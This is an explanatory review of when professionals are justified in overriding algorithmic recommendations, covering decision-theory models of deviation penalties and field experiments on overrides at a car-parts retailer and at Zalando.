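# Justified overrides of algorithmic recommendations, and how organisations reward or punish them

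## What an override is and when it is justified

Many professionals now use software that recommends decisions, such as detaining a defendant, ordering a medical test or refusing a loan. The professional usually keeps the authority to decide otherwise. An override is a decision, by a person with authority over the case, that departs from the recommendation. The possibility of overrides is the main reason for keeping a person in the process, since someone who always followed the software would change nothing. But overrides can also lose whatever accuracy the software offers. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when an expert should overrule a formula, and economists, statisticians and computer scientists have since stated the question more precisely.

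A recommendation proposes an action, whereas a prediction only estimates how likely something is. A 30 per cent risk that a defendant will miss his court date is a prediction. It becomes a recommendation when somebody adds a rule about how much risk warrants detention. In practice, people may treat a prediction as a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to test, though nobody wrote that advice down. Adherence means deciding as the software recommends, whether or not the person agrees. A high adherence rate is weak evidence of trust, because people may have reached the same view on their own, or disagreed and followed the recommendation anyway.

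With two options to choose from, every case ends in one of four ways.

| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person adheres | Right adherence | Wrong adherence |
| Person overrides | Wrong override | Right override |

Override precision is the share of overrides in which the person was right and the software was wrong. With three or more options, an override can also replace one mistake with another. "Right" and "wrong" describe how the case turned out, not whether the person had good reason to decide that way.

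### The broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether informal expert judgment or a statistical rule predicts better when both use the same data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, stresses how narrow this question was. It covered only problems with a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed body of data that a machine could read.

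In the earliest study Meehl found, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had held a job, and added up the scores. His method was right for 86 per cent of the men it marked as likely to keep parole and 51 per cent of those it marked as likely to violate it. The corresponding figures were 85 and 30 per cent for one prison psychiatrist and 80 and 51 per cent for another. The formula did little or no better than the better of the two psychiatrists' figures for each group, but it classified every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in hard cases.

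Later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. Recht reports that a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions found mechanical rules better than clinicians by about five percentage points or more in 46 per cent of them, close in 48 per cent, and clearly worse in fewer than 6 per cent. A 2006 meta-analysis of 48 predictions favoured the statistical method in 52 per cent and the clinician in 10 per cent. Most of these tools were far simpler than current software.

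Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way Meehl kept score. Suppose each prediction is scored against the outcome, and forecasters are judged by their average score over everyone. Among people whose recorded data are identical, the best prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. If 70 of every 100 people with a certain record repay their loans, predicting repayment for all of them is right 70 times. An expert who uses only the same record to pick out 20 of the 100 as defaulters will, on average, catch 6 defaulters and misjudge 14 people who would have paid, for a total of 62 correct predictions. The rule does better as long as the future resembles the past and the expert knows nothing beyond what the record contains.

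Meehl knew that experts sometimes know more than a model does. In his example, an actuarial table puts the chance that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90 per cent, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the estimate to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90. A "broken-leg case" now means one with a rare, decisive fact that the model does not take into account. Meehl granted that clinicians might be good at noticing such facts, but he insisted on checking their exceptions like any other prediction, by counting how often they are right.

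*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 review by Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl, reported that clinicians who saw a formula's result and could depart from it generally did worse than if they had simply followed it. They saw too many cases as exceptions, and their wrong corrections outnumbered their right ones. The three also conjectured that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might gain an advantage, but nobody had properly tested this at the time.

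One problem with the broken-leg example is that it is unusually clear-cut. Anyone can verify a broken leg, and it almost rules out a trip to the cinema. An applicant's evasive manner, or a doctor's sense that a patient looks unwell, may be informative, but such impressions predict the outcome much less reliably and are far more common than broken legs.

### How often an override has to be right

A professional who is good at spotting errors can still override too often. Suppose the software errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and both kinds of error do equal harm. A professional overrides it 120 times and is right in 60. The 60 right overrides remove 60 errors and the 60 wrong ones add 60, so the total stays at 100. Yet this person has considerable skill, since 120 overrides at random would have caught only about 12 of the software's errors.

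Now suppose the software errs in only 20 of the 1,000 cases and the professional still overrides it 120 times. At most 20 of those overrides can be right, because there are only 20 errors to correct, so at least 100 are wrong.

| | Software errs 100 times | Software errs 20 times (best case for the professional) |
|---|---|---|
| Right overrides | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong overrides | 60 | 100 |
| Software errors left standing | 40 | 0 |
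| Total errors | 100 | 100 |

If a tool makes 20 errors and a professional overrides it 120 times, the total rises to 100 even if the professional catches every error. In general, *n* overrides with precision *q* (the share that correct an error) change the number of errors by *n*(1 − 2*q*), so they break even when half of them are correct. With 20 errors to correct, nobody can break even on more than 40 overrides. A habit of overriding that did no harm with an older tool can therefore do considerable harm after an upgrade, because the new tool makes fewer errors to correct.

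The break-even point moves once errors differ in cost. McLaughlin and Spiess write *c*<sub>I</sub> for the cost of playing safe in a case that would have gone well, and *c*<sub>II</sub> for the cost of taking the risk in a case that goes badly. Somebody who puts the chance of a bad outcome at *p* expects to lose *p* × *c*<sub>II</sub> by taking the risk and (1 − *p*) × *c*<sub>I</sub> by playing safe. The two losses are equal at

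*p*\* = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>),

and above that point the safe action is better. (An organisation that punishes mistakes made against the recommendation more heavily than other mistakes adds a deviation penalty, which shifts the threshold that the professional actually applies.)

If a missed diagnosis does nine times as much harm as an unneeded test, the threshold *p*\* is one tenth. A doctor should then order a test that the software advises against whenever the chance of disease exceeds 10 per cent. As a group, such overrides do at least as much good as harm if at least one in ten finds the disease. When doctors skip recommended tests, at least nine in ten of those overrides must be right, because a wrong one does nine times as much harm as a right one prevents.

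Weighing errors this way can reverse the verdict on the 20-error case. If every software error is a missed diagnosis and every override adds a test, the overrides prevent 20 missed diagnoses, a benefit of 180 units, and cause 100 unneeded tests, a harm of 100 units. The overrides were worth making even though they increased the number of errors fivefold. An organisation that sets a single target for override precision, regardless of the override's direction, will discourage some overrides it should want.

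### Grounds for overriding

Override precision describes a batch of decisions, but whether a particular override was justified depends on the person's reasons in that case. An override can be justified on three grounds: the person had information the model lacked, the case fell outside the model's scope, or the person had an aim the model was not designed to serve.

Private information means facts about the case that are available to the person but not to the software. The broken leg is the extreme example. McLaughlin and Spiess give a more ordinary one, where a judge learns something from how a defendant answers questions in court. Their model also allows for information that the software uses and the person lacks, such as patterns from a large database of past defendants. The recommendation is therefore evidence too, and a private fact justifies an override only if it is strong enough to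 move the estimate across the threshold after the person has given the recommendation due weight.

Which information counts as private also changes over time. In 1986 Meehl remarked that machines could barely recognise printed characters, but Recht notes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records. A detail in the clinical notes that once justified an override may now be one of the model's inputs, in which case a doctor who adjusts for it counts it twice.

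A case can also lie outside the model's scope. The argument for following the rule depends on earlier cases like the present one, and a surgeon whose patient has an extremely uncommon condition may have none. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. To override for this reason, the professional need not know any decisive fact about the outcome, only that the case differs from those used to build the model. That difference makes the recommendation less reliable but doesn't show what to do instead, so the override is justified only if the professional's own judgment is better than the weakened recommendation.

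Finally, the professional may have to serve an aim that the model does not account for. A bail tool that predicts missed court dates and new offences leaves out the harm of detention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a way of evaluating such decisions that weighs the harm of detention as well as that of the offence. In lending, D'Amour (2025) observes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that mistaken approvals mainly hurt the lender, while mistaken refusals mainly hurt the applicant. A loan officer whose bank wants to widen access to credit can override a refusal without disputing the predicted risk, and a tally based on repayment alone will probably count some of those overrides as errors. This justification is also the easiest to abuse, because a person can find a neglected aim behind almost any decision.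 It seems to hold only for aims that the organisation or the law has given the professional.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

An override is justified if it was the better choice given what the person knew at the time, whatever happened afterwards. The doctor in the example who orders a test at a 15 per cent risk has decided well, even though the test will find nothing 85 times in 100.

People accept this distinction in principle but have trouble applying it. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. The classic demonstration is *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In its first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart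 condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although they were given the same odds both times.

Each student saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably shrank the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64, though that estimate is much less precise.

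Outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that a reviewer who does not know what the professional knew may reasonably take a disaster as a hint that there were warning signs. That reasoning no longer applies once the reviewer has the same information as the professional, which is a reason to record the grounds for an override before anyone learns the result. According to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), using outcomes to measure decision quality directly requires strong assumptions, for instance that the decision-maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. One failed override is very weak evidence about the person who made it, but a long run of similar decisions may be much better evidence because luck tends to even out.

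### Results that nobody observes

Even a long run of decisions is useful only if their outcomes can be observed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem that the outcome of the option not taken is never seen. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases him. The same problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

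D'Amour met the problem while advising a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the repayment records to see who was right. It had no records for loans that an officer had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made. The same applies to overrides, so a manager who looks only at visible failures will see the mistakes of officers who lend against a model's advice but miss the mistakes of officers who refuse loans it recommends.

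Suppose all 120 overrides in the 1,000-case example were refusals of applicants whom the software would have approved. The officer made 120 fewer errors than the software if all of those applicants would have defaulted, and 120 more if all would have repaid. The difference could be anywhere in that range of 240 based on the data alone. This agrees with the formula that D'Amour draws from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which the width of the uncertainty is twice the share of cases that the person refused and the software would have approved, provided both kinds of error count equally.

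Refused applicants' outcomes can be estimated by assuming that they would have behaved like approved applicants with the same file, but the officer may have refused them because of something outside the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this as a compounding problem, and obtains exact estimates only by assuming, in effect, that the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing. That assumption leaves out the officer's private information, which may have justified the override.

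A randomised trial can better answer a narrower question, whether the recommendations improve human decisions overall. If cases are randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, the two groups should contain about the same number of would-be defaulters. So if one group has fewer defaults among its approved loans, more of its would-be defaulters must have been refused. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this comparison to measure the recommendations' overall effect, but it cannot show whether each individual refusal was right.

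### Overriding too much and too little

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it forecasts more accurately than a person, and automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The usual source for algorithm aversion is a 2015 study of statistical forecasting models by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, but people often overstate its findings. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that participants turned away from the model after seeing it err, but those who had not seen it err chose it more often than a human forecast. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph and then received identical advice under different labels. They moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from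 an algorithm and 30 per cent when they thought it came from other people, though it was always an average of earlier guesses. Experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. On over-reliance, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, found that reviewers' decisions did not systematically depend on which of two models' scores they saw. The paper warns against reading this as proof of good oversight, and reviewers who ignored the scores could have produced the same result.

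## Formal models of a penalty for deviating

McLaughlin and Spiess modelled how decisions change under a deviation penalty, which is the extra loss from a mistake made against the recommendation. They first circulated the model in August 2022 and revised it in January 2024. It is a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) depends on decisions made by another (the agent).

### How the penalty moves the threshold

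The principal designs the software, and the agent decides cases with its help. Suppose the agent is a judge deciding on bail. Before a case arrives, the principal chooses a rule that turns the software's data into one of two recommendations, "safe" (detain) or "risky" (release). The judge and the software share some facts about the case, such as the defendant's record. The judge also has private information, and the software has information that reaches the judge only through the recommendation. The judge decides based on the shared facts, the private information and the recommendation, and the outcome is then good or bad.

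As before, the principal loses *c*<sub>I</sub> when the judge wrongly plays safe and *c*<sub>II</sub> when the judge wrongly takes the risk. The judge bears the same losses, plus a penalty (Δ<sub>I</sub> or Δ<sub>II</sub>) if the mistake went against the recommendation, so an override that turns out to be right is not penalised.

| Recommendation | Decision | Judge's loss if the outcome is good | Judge's loss if the outcome is bad |
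|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | *c*<sub>I</sub> | 0 |
| Safe | Risky (override) | 0 | *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub> |
| Risky | Safe (override) | *c*<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub> | 0 |
| Risky | Risky | 0 | *c*<sub>II</sub> |

Let *p* be the judge's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, after giving the recommendation its due weight. Without a penalty, the threshold is still *p*\* = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub>). With one, taking the risk against a "safe" recommendation has an expected cost of *p*(*c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>), while playing safe still costs (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>I</sub>. The two are equal at

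*p*<sub>safe</sub> = *c*<sub>I</sub> / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>II</sub>).

If the software recommends "risky", the penalty falls on playing safe, and the same comparison gives

*p*<sub>risky</sub> = (*c*<sub>I</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>) / (*c*<sub>I</sub> + *c*<sub>II</sub> + Δ<sub>I</sub>).

Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly detaining a defendant and 3 for wrongly releasing one. A judge should then detain when the risk is above 0.25. A penalty of 4 for wrongly releasing a defendant against a recommendation to detain lowers this threshold to 0.125. A judge who puts the risk at 0.2 should release the defendant, because the expected loss is 0.6 for release and 0.8 for detention. With the penalty, the judge's expected loss from release is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so the judge detains. A penalty of 1 for wrongly detaining a defendant against a recommendation to release raises the threshold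 from 0.25 to 0.4. The judge then releases a defendant whose risk is 0.3, although detention would be the better choice.

The penalty need not be official. McLaughlin and Spiess mention audits, malpractice suits, and a hiring manager having to explain a poor employee whom the software advised against. They expect the penalty to be lopsided, because a judge who detains a harmless person rarely hears about it. They also show that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, produces the same pattern if people treat the recommendation as their starting point. With costs of 1 and 3, someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would use thresholds of about 0.14 and 0.4 even without a penalty. The model contains no data, but McLaughlin and Spiess think Alex Albright's research on bail decisions in Kentucky may show the effect.

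Some organisations penalise every override, successful or not, for instance by demanding a written justification or a supervisor's signature. McLaughlin and Spiess treat this as a separate case. With costs of 1 and 3, a fixed penalty of 0.4 per override lowers the threshold after a "safe" recommendation from 0.25 to 0.15, and any penalty above 1 rules out overriding that recommendation. The judge would then detain even a defendant who was certain to return. A penalty only for failed overrides can't have that effect, because a judge who is certain of being right doesn't expect to incur it.

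### What the penalty costs the organisation

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that heavier penalties never reduce either adherence or the principal's losses. The size of the damage can be calculated in their simplest example, where the agent and the software each have a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The software recommends "safe" when its number exceeds 0.5. With error costs of 1 and 3 again, the principal's average loss per case is as follows.

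| How the agent decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Alone, without software | 0.375 |
| With the recommendation and no penalty | 0.188 |
| With a penalty of 4 for failed risks | 0.195 |
| Always follows "safe", uses judgment after "risky" | 0.219 |
| Always follows both recommendations | 0.500 |

In this example, a penalty larger than the harm raises the average loss by only about 4 per cent, because in most of the cases it affects, the wrong choice is not much worse than the right one. Penalties on both sides do far more damage. If they are so heavy that the agent always follows the software, decisions become worse than the agent's unaided ones. The paper shows more generally that a recommendation can do more harm than good when the agent is afraid to depart from it. Without penalties, this cannot happen in the model, since a person who interprets a recommendation correctly can always ignore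 it.

The penalty also makes the overrides look better. With no penalty, the agent in this example overrides one "safe" recommendation in eight, and 87.5 per cent of those overrides turn out well. With the penalty of 4, it overrides one in sixteen, and nearly 94 per cent turn out well. The penalty has only stopped the less certain overrides, most of which were worth making, but a manager who tracked override precision would conclude that it was improving judgment.

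### Changing what the software shows

McLaughlin and Spiess take as given that failed overrides are punished more than other mistakes, and ask what a designer could do about it. Ending the extra punishment is the obvious remedy, but lawsuits and loss aversion are largely outside a designer's control.

One option is to give the penalised recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to overrule "safe", the software can reserve it for cases with a higher predicted risk and recommend "risky" in some cases near the cutoff. Even without a penalty, the best advice is not always what the software would choose if it decided alone. In the example, software deciding alone would choose "safe" whenever its number exceeded 0.25, but the best cutoff for advising a person is 0.5, because the person adds information. A penalty of 4 raises the best cutoff to 0.52. Using that cutoff instead of 0.5 reduces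 the average loss only from 0.1953 to 0.1950, which recovers about a twenty-fifth of the damage done by the penalty.

A second option is to let the software answer "don't know", as Shashikumar and colleagues proposed in 2021 for an algorithm that predicts sepsis. In the same example, a well-placed third answer cuts the average loss to 0.128. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the extra detail in a three-way answer, which would cut the loss from 0.188 to 0.125 even without a penalty. The rest comes from cases where the person no longer has a recommendation to defy. With this option, some way of giving recommendations always does at least as well as the person alone or the software alone, whichever is better, provided nobody penalises mistakes made after a "don't know".

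For tools that show only a risk score, which people may treat as a recommendation, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores near the middle. In their second example, each kind of error counts as a loss of 1, and the risk is the average of the software's number and the agent's. If the software's number is 0.6, playing safe is right whenever the agent's is above 0.4. With a penalty of 2 for failed risks, an agent who sees the score always plays safe. An agent who doesn't see it assumes that the software's number is about 0.5 and takes the risk whenever their own is 0.5 or lower. This is a mistake only when the agent's number is between 0.4 and 0.5, so withholding the score does more good than harm, though it could only do harm if the agent faced no penalty.

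All three remedies require the designer to know which mistakes the organisation punishes and roughly how severely. The result about shifting the cutoff also assumes that the agent's and the software's information are independent given the facts they share, and that each can be summarised by a single number that rises with risk. The proof covers only small penalties. The agent must also interpret each message correctly. A doctor who took a missing score as a sign of high risk would still worry about deviating from an implied recommendation, and a court reviewing a death might ask why she went ahead when the software could not give an answer.

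### Rewarding overrides instead

An organisation that wants more independent judgment might pay for successful overrides, but a reward can distort decisions as easily as a penalty. Suppose a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to detain earns a bonus of 4 if the release goes well. Detaining the defendant now also means giving up the chance of that bonus, so the risk threshold for detention becomes (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 3), or 0.625. A judge who puts the risk at 0.5 would therefore release the defendant, although the principal's expected loss from release is three times that from detention.

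A bonus for successful releases can offset a penalty for failed ones. The threshold returns to 0.25 if the ratio of penalty to bonus equals the ratio of the two error costs, so a penalty of 4 needs a bonus of 4/3. This works because a court sees how every released defendant behaves. It cannot work for overrides that detain a defendant, because nobody learns whether that defendant would have returned.

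Experts may also override to look skilled. Suppose an employer judges its analysts before any results are in, and only skilled analysts have private information. If unskilled analysts always followed the software, any override would be proof of skill, so an unskilled analyst could appear skilled simply by overriding. If the software errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, 200 random overrides would raise the total to about 260 errors. A penalty for failed overrides would help because it would fall mostly on analysts without private information.

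McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this kind of exception. Their case against penalties assumes that the agent otherwise wants what the principal wants, and they note that a penalty may improve decisions when the two already disagree. For example, a loan officer on commission might care only a third as much about a default as the bank does, and so treat both errors as costing 1. Without a penalty, he would lend at any default risk up to 0.5. A penalty of 2 for defaults on loans that the software advised against would lower his threshold to the bank's 0.25, but only when the software advises refusal.

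### Learning whether the software is better

An organisation has to know how good its software is compared with its staff to set a sensible penalty or reward. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) studied whether a supervisor can learn this from experience. In their model, a machine repeatedly makes the same kind of high-stakes decision, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and a supervisor who can overrule it gradually revises her belief about which of them is better.

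The doctor sees only part of the evidence because she never learns what a skipped biopsy would have found, a problem known as selective labels. She could settle the matter by performing, for a while, every biopsy that either she or the machine recommends, but the stakes are high, so she focuses on making the best choice for each patient.

De Véricourt and Gurkan identify situations in which the decision-maker never makes up her mind about the machine, regularly overruling it but never ignoring it completely. In other cases, she may come to believe, wrongly, that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), an announcement from the researchers' own business school, concludes that people who keep overriding a good algorithm need not be averse to algorithms, since they may never have received the evidence that would change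 their minds.

A deviation penalty can make this problem worse. If a court punishes failed releases, fewer defendants will be released against advice, and only those releases could show that the advice to detain was too strict. The software may also get worse if its developers retrain it on users' decisions, because an expert's override is a sign that the software was wrong about the case. If experts follow advice they disagree with to avoid a penalty, the developers will mistake their decisions for confirmation that the advice was right.

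### Who should have the final say

In the models so far, the agent gets private information without any effort. In practice, someone has to interview the applicant or read the whole file. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how the right to decide affects a person's willingness to do that work.

In their model, a firm must choose among projects whose values nobody knows at first. The employee can try to learn the values, and more effort raises the chance of success. The software identifies them with a fixed probability at no extra cost, and then always picks the project worth most to the firm. The employee prefers a different project, worth somewhat less to the firm. Whichever of the two has authority chooses the project if informed and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. If neither is informed, the firm does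 nothing.

Suppose the firm gains 1 from its favourite option and 0.9 from the employee's, while the employee gains 1 from his favourite and 0.5 from the firm's. The software finds the firm's favourite 40 per cent of the time. If the employee has authority but learns nothing, he can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the software's proposals, so learning is worth 0.8 to him. If the software has authority, his knowledge matters only in the 60 per cent of cases where the software fails, so learning is worth 0.6. Under one of the effort costs that Athey and colleagues use, his chances of learning are also 0.8 and 0.6. The firm then earns 0.80 on average if the employee decides and 0.72 if the software does.

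Without software, this employee would always find out and the firm would earn 0.90, so it has lost money by installing a mediocre tool. The firm does better by giving authority to the software than by leaving it with the employee only if the software succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time. To do better than it would with no software, it needs a success rate above about 89 per cent. These figures assume an employee whose effort responds strongly to what is at stake for him. Athey and colleagues show that the firm always wants better software if effort responds weakly enough, or if the two parties' interests are far enough apart. Where effort responds strongly, they argue, a firm might even prefer a tool that sometimes proposes projects the employee particularly dislikes, since he will work harder to avoid them. That seems risky for a hospital or a court, where the bad proposals would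 affect patients and defendants.

In the basic version of this model, nobody misjudges a project after looking into it, so the model leaves out the mistaken overrides that make organisations wary of discretion. But it shows a drawback of penalties that the McLaughlin–Spiess model leaves out. A professional who is formally allowed to override, but is afraid to whenever the software has made a recommendation, is in the same position as the employee without authority. In the example, his chance of finding out anything useful falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The organisation then loses private information that he would otherwise have gathered, as well as the information he has but is afraid to use.

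## Company experiments that blocked or allowed overrides

The better staff are at overriding software, the more an organisation loses when they are afraid to do it. Their skill is hard to judge from company records, which rarely show what the rejected option would have earned (the selective labels problem). Records can show how often managers follow the software, which Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* examines at the fashion chain Zara.

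A company can measure what overrides are worth by letting managers propose them as usual and choosing at random which ones take effect. The allowed and blocked overrides then come from the same people acting for the same reasons, so any difference in profit too large to be luck must come from the overrides. The comparison gives the average value of a group of overrides but can't show whether a particular one was justified.

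### Car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software forecast demand for each product in each store from local car registrations, the weather and past sales, and recommended removing products that sold poorly. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products on the shelves. For 12 months, the retailer ignored these overrides in some randomly chosen stores and followed them in others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from George Mason University, Kushwaha's employer.

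On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They raised it by more than 23 per cent for growth-stage products (those new to the market) but lowered it for mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority of the range.

The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for the software to learn from, while buyers can ask their suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, its replacement parts usually come through a dealership, and dealerships buy directly from manufacturers such as Bosch. Those manufacturers therefore know how a new part is selling before independent retailers do. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers often discuss how new parts are selling, which gave the buyers information the software lacked.

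The overall loss of 5.77 per cent is partly due to the product range. A chain with the same buyers and software but many more new products might have gained from overrides. The experiment also tested only decisions to keep products that the software had marked for removal, so it didn't test how well buyers could spot products that the software wrongly recommended keeping.

A more recent experiment had the opposite average result. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) studied a spare-parts chain that let its merchants change the demand forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. The test involved 24 merchants and 17,476 products. The merchants changed the forecast for about four in five established products, and profitability was 4.92 per cent higher with their adjustments than with full automation, so frequent overriding is not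 proof of bad judgment.

Even a merchant with private information can make a forecast worse, because each adjustment also adds some noise of its own. Kesavan and colleagues write ε for the algorithm's error and η for the merchant's adjustment. The variance of the error after the adjustment is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η),

so the adjustment reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η). In other words, merchants have to lean against the algorithm's errors strongly enough to make up for the noise they add. At this chain they did. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. Better forecasts and higher profits did not always go together, however. For products from large suppliers, the adjustments raised profits without clearly improving accuracy.

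The two experiments differed both in the kind of override they tested and in which products the merchants reviewed. The buyers in the 2020 study were defending products that already looked like poor sellers. The results therefore don't show whether managers should correct forecasts and leave the final decision to the software. That arrangement could make sense if merchants know a lot about demand but are bad at weighing it against the cost of holding stock. A direct test would compare both kinds of override at the same company.

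### Zalando's discounts

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, gives its software more authority. For each product in each country, the software forecasts weekly sales at 15 possible discounts of up to 70 per cent and chooses one. The resulting price stands unless the manager responsible for that part of the range overrides it, and managers can only make the discount deeper. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that such overrides affected about 7 per cent of daily prices and accounted for 15 per cent of revenue.

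Huelden and colleagues wanted to know whether Zalando could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. They used the company's existing tools to predict the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. To limit the commercial risk, they began with a 15-day pilot on the lower-ranked half, covering about 32,000 products in 12 countries. They randomly chose which groups of products had their overrides blocked, and kept similar products in the same group because a shopper who finds one dress too expensive may buy another like it. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change their behaviour in response.

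A larger 13-day experiment then covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked every override in the treatment group, regardless of rank. The table shows the effects for products on which managers had proposed an override.

| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, lower-ranked half only | −60% | +237% |
| Larger experiment, all overrides | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
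| Larger experiment, higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% |
| Larger experiment, lower-ranked half | −21% | +10.5% (not significant) |

The 237 per cent is less dramatic than it looks because it is measured against a small total. With the overrides in place, one half of the pilot's products would have made a profit and the other half a loss. Blocking the same kind of override in the larger experiment had a much less certain effect on profit, which Huelden and colleagues attribute to the smaller number of observations. The evidence for blocking low-ranked overrides therefore comes mainly from the pilot. The larger experiment gives better evidence for keeping managers' high-ranked overrides, since profit on those products fell by about a third without them.

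When Zalando blocked all overrides, revenue and profit each fell by about 4 per cent across its whole range, including the great majority of products that no manager had touched. Neither fall was statistically significant. Good and bad overrides were partly cancelling out, so the overall result doesn't show how much individual overrides mattered.

The managers applied the same discount in every country, which was one weakness of their pricing. An average category contains about 39,000 products, so setting separate prices for each market by hand would take too long. If a jacket sells slowly in one country and well in another, a 40 per cent discount in both may clear the stock in the first, but it loses revenue in the second from customers who would have paid more. The algorithm can discount the jacket in the first country and leave its price unchanged in the second. Prices varied more between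 countries after Zalando blocked the overrides.

It is hard to say how much of the harm came from uniformity, because blocking an override also removed a deeper discount. Prices in the pilot therefore both rose by about 30 per cent and became more varied. To separate the two effects, Zalando would have to let managers choose the average discount while the software spread it across countries.

Huelden and colleagues attribute the good overrides to the limits Zalando puts on its algorithm. The algorithm can change a price only so far from one week to the next, because its forecasts are unreliable for prices far from those already tried. A manager who knows the market can go beyond these limits when there is a good reason to. If this explanation is right, part of the value of overrides comes from the limits, and it could shrink as companies trust their software enough to relax them.

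### Choosing which overrides to honour

Zalando's results suggest that a company could block the overrides it expects to do badly and accept the rest. Ranking overrides by expected performance needs no new data and can be done before the outcome is known, so it avoids judging managers by their luck.

The ranking's weakness is that it relies on the company's own forecasts to assess managers' overrides. Suppose a manager knows that a style has gone out of fashion, but the forecast doesn't reflect this. It will overestimate sales at the higher price, and her discount will look like a waste of margin. In a broken-leg case like this, the system could block the override that the company most needs. The ranking may still be useful on average, but a company that relied on it would be wise to let through a random sample of low-ranked overrides to keep checking whether they do badly. It would also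 have to watch how managers respond, because the category managers in the pilot didn't know that anyone was blocking their prices, and people who do know might stop proposing unusual ones.

Judging by the spare-parts data, gross margin could be a simpler way to decide which products merchants may adjust. When Kesavan and colleagues divided products into ten equal groups by gross margin, the two highest-margin groups accounted for 97 per cent of the net gain from merchants' adjustments. In some of the lower-margin groups, automation earned more. Allowing adjustments only in the groups where they seemed to help would have increased the total gain by about 10 per cent, though that figure is probably too high because it comes from choosing the groups after seeing the results. The larger benefit might be saving merchants' time, since they could skip four-fifths of the products and lose very little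 of the gain.

Companies can also choose whether a person or a model handles a case before either has made a decision. For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (2018 or earlier), Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American company that sells aluminium to other businesses. Its salespeople set a price for each order, often after talking to the client. The researchers built a statistical model of each salesperson from that person's past prices, using facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the identity of the client. The model lacked information from those conversations, such as how urgently a client seemed to need a delivery, but its prices also didn't vary with a salesperson's mood.

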